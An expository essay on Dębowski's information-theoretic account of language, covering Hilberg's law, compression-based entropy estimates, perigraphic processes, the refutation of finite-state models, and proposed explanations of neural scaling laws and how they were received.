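Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, compressed 20 corpora of up to 7.8 gigabytes in English, French, Russian, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. They ran 7-Zip's PPM compressor on the first 64 characters of each corpus, then the first 128, and so on, and recorded the bits per character. In the large corpora, changes of topic made this figure oscillate as the length grew, so they shuffled the documents and averaged the results of ten shuffles.

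Takahira and his colleagues fitted the bits per character with h + A·n^(β−1), where h is the entropy rate and n is the number of characters. The total number of bits therefore exceeds hn by A·n^β. The mean β across the texts was 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and Dębowski's later work rounds it to 0.8. With β = 0.8, doubling the length of the blocks raises the estimate of their shared information by 74%. Because β hardly depended on the language, the team suggested that all languages are equally hard to learn to predict.

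The exponential of the same expression fitted better and gave a β of 0.88. Like the simpler curve, it approaches its limit as a power law with exponent β for very long texts, so the better fit suggests that β is closer to 0.9 than to 0.8. It gave an entropy rate for English of 1.13 bits per character, compared with 1.30 for the simpler curve. Both estimates are well above zero, and Takahira and colleagues rejected Hilberg's original claim that the rate is zero.

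An exponent estimated by compression is only an upper bound, because a compressor's slowness in learning also counts as excess. On coin tosses, the Lempel-Ziv code, which is also universal, uses about A/log n more bits per symbol than the entropy rate. Its total excess is therefore about A·n/log n, which gives an exponent of 1 even though the tosses share no information. PPM's excess on coin tosses grows only as log n, but nobody knows how much of its excess on English is information that the text really shares. The true exponent could be 0.8, 0.3 or 0. Hilberg's hypothesis requires only that it be above zero, so the measurements are compatible with the hypothesis but don't prove it. Estimates from human guessing give an upper bound of about 0.5.

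The 7-Zip program also limits contexts to 32 characters, so it is not strictly universal. When Takahira and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, the curve barely changed at large sizes, so most of the measured growth depends little on sentence order. One would expect this result if each sentence stated a separate fact, but also if the compressor were just learning a growing number of common phrases.

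*Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* counts PPM words in 35 plays by Shakespeare and in a random permutation of their characters. In the plays, the vocabulary grows stepwise as a power law, while theory predicts that it stays bounded in the permutation. The PPM vocabulary is also bounded for a Markov process of order k, in which each symbol depends only on the previous k. The bound is about D^k words, where D is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For k = 5 and 27 symbols, this is 14 million, more than a text of ten million characters can contain. A text of that length could therefore rule out only Markov processes with small k, whose vocabularies would level off before the text ends.

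The step from words to facts is weaker still. The theorem makes vocabulary an upper limit on the number of facts, so a growing vocabulary doesn't show that the number of facts grows too. In the version of the Santa Fe process with changing facts, shared information grows as a power law while the number of permanent facts has an exponent of zero. Dębowski describes his conclusion that language may be perigraphic as "weak inductive inference".

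### Against finite-state models

A machine with K hidden states cannot obey Hilberg's law, because its past output affects its future output only through the current state, which carries at most log₂ K bits. Two adjacent blocks of 10,000 tokens from the Santa Fe process with α = 2 share 81 bits, so a finite-state machine would need at least 2^81 states, or about 2.4 × 10^24, to match them.

The conflict is certain only in the limit of infinitely long blocks. A computer with a gigabyte of memory is also a finite-state machine, with 2 to the power of 8 billion states, and it would run out of states only when the blocks reached about 10^20 tokens. The argument rules out finite-state machines as an exact theory of endless text, but a large machine may still be a good approximation.

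This version of the argument uses Shannon information, which is zero once the facts are fixed, so it does not cover perigraphic processes. With Kolmogorov complexity, the limit of log₂ K no longer holds. A coin whose bias is a number that no program can calculate has only one state, so the limit would be log₂ 1 = 0. Yet the two halves of a long record of tosses share information, because each gradually reveals the digits of the bias. Problem 4 in the book's conclusion was to prove that no finite-state process is perigraphic, even with such uncomputable probabilities.

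Dębowski solved the problem nine months after the book came out, in *A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models through Zipf’s Law for Factual Knowledge* (2021). He began with machines whose next state follows from the current state and the symbol just written. He estimated the number of states by finding the smallest machine that explains a text nearly as well as a universal code does. The estimate converges to the true number as the text grows. An argument like the one for PPM words then shows that the growth exponent of shared information cannot be larger than that of the estimate. If the true number is finite, both exponents are zero. Dębowski extended this result to all finite-state processes.

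In his Oxford lecture, Dębowski limits the shared information of a process with K states and D symbols to roughly 2DK log n. With 1,000 states and 27 symbols, the limit is 54,000·log n, which is large, but any power law with a positive exponent eventually exceeds it. A perigraphic process has such an exponent, so it cannot be finite-state.

The same paper introduces the Oracle process, a simple perigraphic process with a finite alphabet. A monkey types 0s and 1s at random until it types a 2. The digits before the 2 give the number of a fact in binary without its leading 1, as in Dębowski's spelling of Santa Fe tokens. An "oracle" that holds all the facts then adds the bit for that fact. After 102, for example, it adds the sixth fact, because 6 is 110 in binary. If the monkey types a 0 or 1 with probability θ and a 2 otherwise, the number of facts in a text grows as a power of its length,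 with exponent 1/(1 − log₂ θ), which is 1/2 for θ = 1/2. The algorithmic shared information and the estimated number of states grow with the same exponent, so the bound in the proof can be exact. The random typing accounts only for Zipf's law here, while Hilberg's law comes from the oracle's consistent answers.

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky rejected finite-state models because of syntax. In "the mouse the cat chased escaped", one clause sits inside another, and English grammar allows this nesting to continue without limit. Each noun needs its own verb, and the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns, so a machine with a fixed number of states can't match them all once the nesting is deep enough. Dębowski's argument uses Santa Fe texts, which are just lists of statements, and requires an unlimited stock of facts instead of unlimited nesting. Dębowski calls his argument hypothetical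 because it refutes finite-state models of language only if language obeys Hilberg's law.

### Can the growth of facts be measured?

No one knows whether a program could estimate the exponent for facts from ever longer samples of text. Dębowski suspects that it is impossible without restricting the kinds of process considered. A researcher would have to extract statements that recur in a text and show that the facts are independent. The second step is harder because a list of bits can look random even when a short program prints it, as the binary digits of π do. Facts that change very slowly would also look permanent in any finite sample.

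A source is not perigraphic if a computable upper estimate of shared information grows more slowly than any power of the text length. Compression experiments can therefore rule out that a source is perigraphic, but they cannot confirm it.

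## From the book to neural scaling laws, and how it was received

The book's Chapter 8, *Power Laws for Information*, mentions artificial intelligence as a possible field of application. In January 2020, before the book came out, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction loss falls as a power of the amount of training text, of the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and of the computation used for training. Dębowski began connecting this neural scaling law with Hilberg's law in 2023.

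The loss is the average surprise per token, in bits. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8, the surprise is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. Even a perfect model has a loss of h, the entropy rate, so the theory concerns the excess loss, the part above h.

### Why Hilberg's law limits learning

Suppose that text obeys Hilberg's law exactly, with H(t) = ht + A·t^β. For a reader who knows the first t tokens, the next s tokens contain on average

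H(t + s) − H(t) = hs + A·((t + s)^β − t^β)

bits of new information. A model trained on those t tokens cannot have a smaller average loss on the next s, because the training data are its only source of information about the text. If s is much smaller than t, the last term is about Aβs·t^(β−1). The excess loss per token is therefore at least about Aβ·t^(β−1), which means that it falls no faster than t^(β−1).

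In the Santa Fe process with α = 2, A is 1.38 and β is one half. The excess is at least 0.0069 bits per token after 10,000 tokens and 0.00069 after a million. Each new topic adds one bit, so these numbers are also the probabilities that the next token names a new topic.

A limit on the size of the model has a similar effect. A model whose parameters hold n bits can store at most n of the facts in a Santa Fe process. Its loss is lowest when it stores the facts about the n most common topics. The excess loss is then proportional to the total probability of the rarer topics, which falls as n^−(α−1). Since β = 1/α, the exponent α − 1 equals (1 − β)/β.

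### From word frequencies to prediction loss

In his 2025 paper, Dębowski derives Heaps' law from Zipf's law, Hilberg's law from Heaps' law, and neural scaling from Hilberg's law. The usual forms of these laws describe totals, such as the number of distinct words so far, but a scaling law depends on increments. A total can stay close to a power law even while it hardly grows for a stretch, so Dębowski uses "differential" versions, which describe how many new words or bits each further token adds.

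Zipf's law leads easily to Heaps' law if words are independent draws. For other stationary texts, Dębowski has to limit how strongly one occurrence of a word raises the chance of another. He assumes that a word of probability p recurs at any given distance with a probability of at most a constant times p^δ, where δ is at most 1. If the constant is 1, a one-in-a-million word has at most a one-in-a-million chance of recurring at a given distance when δ = 1, but up to a one-in-a-thousand chance when δ = 1/2. Real words come in bursts, so language may need a δ below 1. A smaller δ weakens the guarantee on the rate of new words, which falls as t^(−(1−β)/δ). For β = 0.8, the guaranteed rate falls as t^−0.4 when δ = 1/2, compared with t^−0.2 when δ = 1.

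The step from Heaps' law to Hilberg's law depends on the strongest assumption. Words drawn independently with Zipfian probabilities satisfy Zipf's and Heaps' laws but violate Hilberg's. To exclude such texts, Dębowski assumes that every token splits into a topic and a fact about it, as in the Santa Fe process. The facts must be independent of the choice of topics, and each must add at least a fixed amount of information to the facts before it. He calls this representation "highly idealized" and hopes to replace it with a more general condition, such as strong nonergodicity, using the theorem about facts and words from the book.

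The "facts" in this step could also be the spellings of words, rather than facts about the world. If the spellings are arbitrary enough, a reader has to learn each one once and can then recognise it. Learning a growing vocabulary would produce the same power law as learning a growing body of knowledge. Dębowski accepts both interpretations and suggests that the two kinds of information may be similar in size.

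The last step, from Hilberg's law to neural scaling, applies to any process that satisfies the law's differential form, even a nonstationary one. The bound describes the worst case, which is the hardest stretch of text after the training data. Dębowski represents a model's size by the entropy of its parameters, which is reasonable, although the number of parameters is a poor measure of how many bits they store.

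Dębowski's treatment of computation is weaker. He measures it by the entropy that remains in the trained model once the training data are known. But if the training program uses no randomness, the data completely determine the model, so this entropy is zero however long training takes. He acknowledges that a complexity measure that includes running time would be more appropriate, and says that nobody seems to have derived the scaling law for computation yet.

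### Learning by memorising

The chain gives only a lower bound on the loss. To get an actual learning curve, one also needs a learner. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed perhaps the simplest one. Each training example consists of a "feature", numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a label that never changes. The learner memorises every pair it sees and makes an error only when it meets a new feature. If feature i has probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

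Σ θ_i·(1 − θ_i)^n,

the probability that the next feature is new. When θ_i is proportional to i^−α with α above 1, the error falls approximately as n^−(1−1/α). Features and labels correspond to the topics and facts of the Santa Fe process, and the exponent is again 1 − β.

Hutter started from the observation that the error of a model with a fixed number of parameters usually falls as n^−1/2 or n^−1, whereas the error of neural networks falls more slowly. He conjectured that any explanation would require data of unlimited complexity. But unlimited complexity alone does not explain the observed exponents. If feature probabilities fall exponentially instead of as a power law, there are still infinitely many features, yet the error falls as 1/n, much faster than in real networks.

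Hutter also computed the learning curve for 20,469 words of an English book. A power law fitted it reasonably well at first, but the error later fell faster, because a finite sample runs out of rare words. He called the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but believed it captured at least one true reason for the scaling laws.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) replaced the features with "quanta", pieces of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks. They assumed that a network learns a quantum after a certain number of relevant examples and that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. These assumptions give the exponents 1 − β for data and (1 − β)/β for parameters.

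They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents did not always match the theory, which predicted that the loss would fall as training time to the power −0.29. The measured power was about −0.45.

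The evidence from language is much less certain. In the Pythia models, a family of networks of different sizes, the loss fell as the number of parameters to the power −0.083. Under the theory, the frequencies of the quanta should then fall as rank to the power −1.083. Michaud and his colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens according to which parameters affected their prediction, and the sizes of the groups fell as rank to the power of about −1.24, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.2 or more. The models improved gradually on most tokens, so each of those predictions would have to depend on many quanta, if discrete quanta exist at all.

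### Comparing the exponents

Compression experiments on large corpora gave a β of about 0.8. In the memorising model, this corresponds to exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters, whereas Kaplan's team measured 0.095 and 0.076. Ten times as much data reduces the excess loss to 63% of its original value with the model's exponent, and to 80% with Kaplan's. To halve the excess loss takes 32 times as much data with the model's exponent, and almost 1,500 times as much with Kaplan's.

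| | Data exponent | Parameter exponent | Excess loss left after a tenfold increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising model, β = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Memorising model, β = 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 76% |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | 0.095 | 0.076 | 80% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 52% |

The second row uses the β from the curve that fitted the compression data better, and its result is much closer to Kaplan's data exponent. Dębowski suggests that the size of the corpora may explain the gap, and says Kaplan's had trillions of tokens. But Kaplan's team used about 23 billion tokens, or 96 gigabytes of text, which is only about twelve times the size of the largest corpus in the compression study.

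A more important difference is that Kaplan's formula has no entropy floor. It lets the loss fall to zero with unlimited data and parameters, so it describes the whole loss, not the excess over h. If h is positive, the whole loss falls proportionally more slowly than the excess, so a fit without a floor gives too small an exponent. However, Dębowski warns in *Multiperiodic Processes* that fitting a power law plus a constant can be numerically unstable.

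*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, did include a floor, and its exponents were much larger than Kaplan's. Dębowski's general theorem gives only upper limits on these exponents: 1 − β for data and (1 − β)/β for parameters. With β = 0.8, Kaplan's values satisfy both limits, but Hoffmann's exceed them. Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 is possible only if β is 0.72 or less. A value that low would be consistent with the compression experiments, which give only an upper bound on β.

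The memorising model also predicts that the data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent. This is true of Hoffmann's figures but not of Kaplan's, in which the data exponent is larger. The order affects how large a model should be for a given amount of data. With β = 0.8, a model should have about six times as many parameters when the data grows tenfold. The formula that Kaplan's team fitted to data and parameters together gives about 23 times as many.

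In his seminar talk *A Simplistic Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Dębowski (2023) called it a "serious challenge" to explain why networks with so many parameters still generalise well, and thought information theory alone was probably too weak a tool for this. Estimates of the exponents also differ widely between studies. Michaud and colleagues compared published values and found them too messy to confirm or contradict their own model.

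### Why real models may learn more slowly

Dębowski's limit allows for a learner that uses everything in its training data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the preceding text a real network can learn to use. Their answer depends on two measurable quantities. The first is how quickly the uncertainty of the next token falls as the context gets longer. By Hilberg's law, the gap between this uncertainty and h shrinks as n^−(1−β) for a context of n tokens. The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, which they describe with the power law n^−c.

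With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√P. A network can detect only correlations stronger than this noise, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2c)). If the network quickly learns to use all the context within that range, its excess loss falls as P^(−(1 − β)/(2c)).

They tested this formula on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, 1 − β is 0.325 and c is 0.88, so the predicted data exponent is 0.185. For WikiText, the values are 0.265 and 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the learning curves of small transformers. Both exponents are also well below Dębowski's limits for these values of β, which are 0.325 and 0.265. On this account, networks learn more slowly than the limit allows because distant correlations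 are hard to distinguish from noise.

These experiments tested the prediction only for useful contexts of up to a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can process more than 100,000. Cagnetta and his colleagues also estimated the fall in uncertainty from the losses of trained networks, so the prediction is not fully independent of the models it describes. But different kinds of network gave consistent estimates.

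Scaling laws may not require a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that networks trained on random walks through graphs show power-law learning, although the walks have no obvious power law. Zipf's law may therefore be one of several causes of scaling laws.

### From lower loss to faster reasoning

Hilberg's law has also appeared in a theory of problem solving. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) considered tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as finding a proof. A solver could try every possible answer, so training helps only by saving time. They proved that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic mutual information between the training data and the solution.

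If this information follows a generalised form of Hilberg's law, then for a solution of T tokens and n training tokens

log speed-up = T^β − βT/n^(1−β).

If T = 1,000 and β = 1/2, the logarithm is 26.6 after 10,000 training tokens and 31.1 after a million, and it can never exceed 31.6. The gap below that limit shrinks as n^(β−1), the same power as in Dębowski's bound on the loss.

Achille and Soatto also showed that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the source of the data. If a short program could generate all the data, further training would soon stop helping. Like Hutter, they conclude that endless power-law improvement needs a source of unlimited complexity, a condition that perigraphic processes meet. Dębowski thinks Achille and Soatto's work may help repair his own treatment of computation.

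### Reception

Machine learning researchers have mainly credited the memorising explanation to people other than Dębowski. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) attributes it to Hutter and to Michaud's team, and *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) calls it the "Hutter model". In his 2023 talk, Dębowski said that both had "independently reinvented" Santa Fe processes, which he had been studying since 2002. The mathematics supports the comparison, and neither Hutter's paper nor the one by Michaud's team cites him. However, Michaud's team knew Hutter's paper and described it as arguably the closest earlier work to their own.

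Dębowski had doubts about how far the comparison extends to real language. He asked whether a program could split the statements in a text into topics and facts, and whether two statements on the same topic would always state the same fact. He argued that even if such statements agreed only when close together in the text, the text would still have some properties of a Santa Fe process.

In the one published exchange, Dębowski remarked that Cagnetta's team had assumed Hilberg's law without referring to earlier work on it, and that his own derivation did not need their assumption about correlations. A later version of their paper cites Hilberg, the compression study and Dębowski's 2025 paper, but not the book, and describes his construction as highly stylized. Dębowski himself presents it as an abstraction, not a literal account of how people write. His derivation gives a limit for any learner,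 while theirs predicts the learning curves of particular networks.

There is less evidence that information theorists and linguists have responded to the book. A web search found no full-length review, although a specialist journal or mathematical reviewing database may contain one. A quantitative linguistics course in Barcelona has the book on its reading list.

Dębowski has presented the ideas to machine-learning audiences at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2022, at a joint seminar of a Max Planck institute and UCLA in May 2023, and at the Agents, AI & Alignment Workshop in Oxford in March 2024. In Oxford, he introduced the neural scaling law before any of the older laws and asked whether it was linked to Zipf's law. He left the question of whether ideas like the Santa Fe process apply to natural language and neural models to further research.
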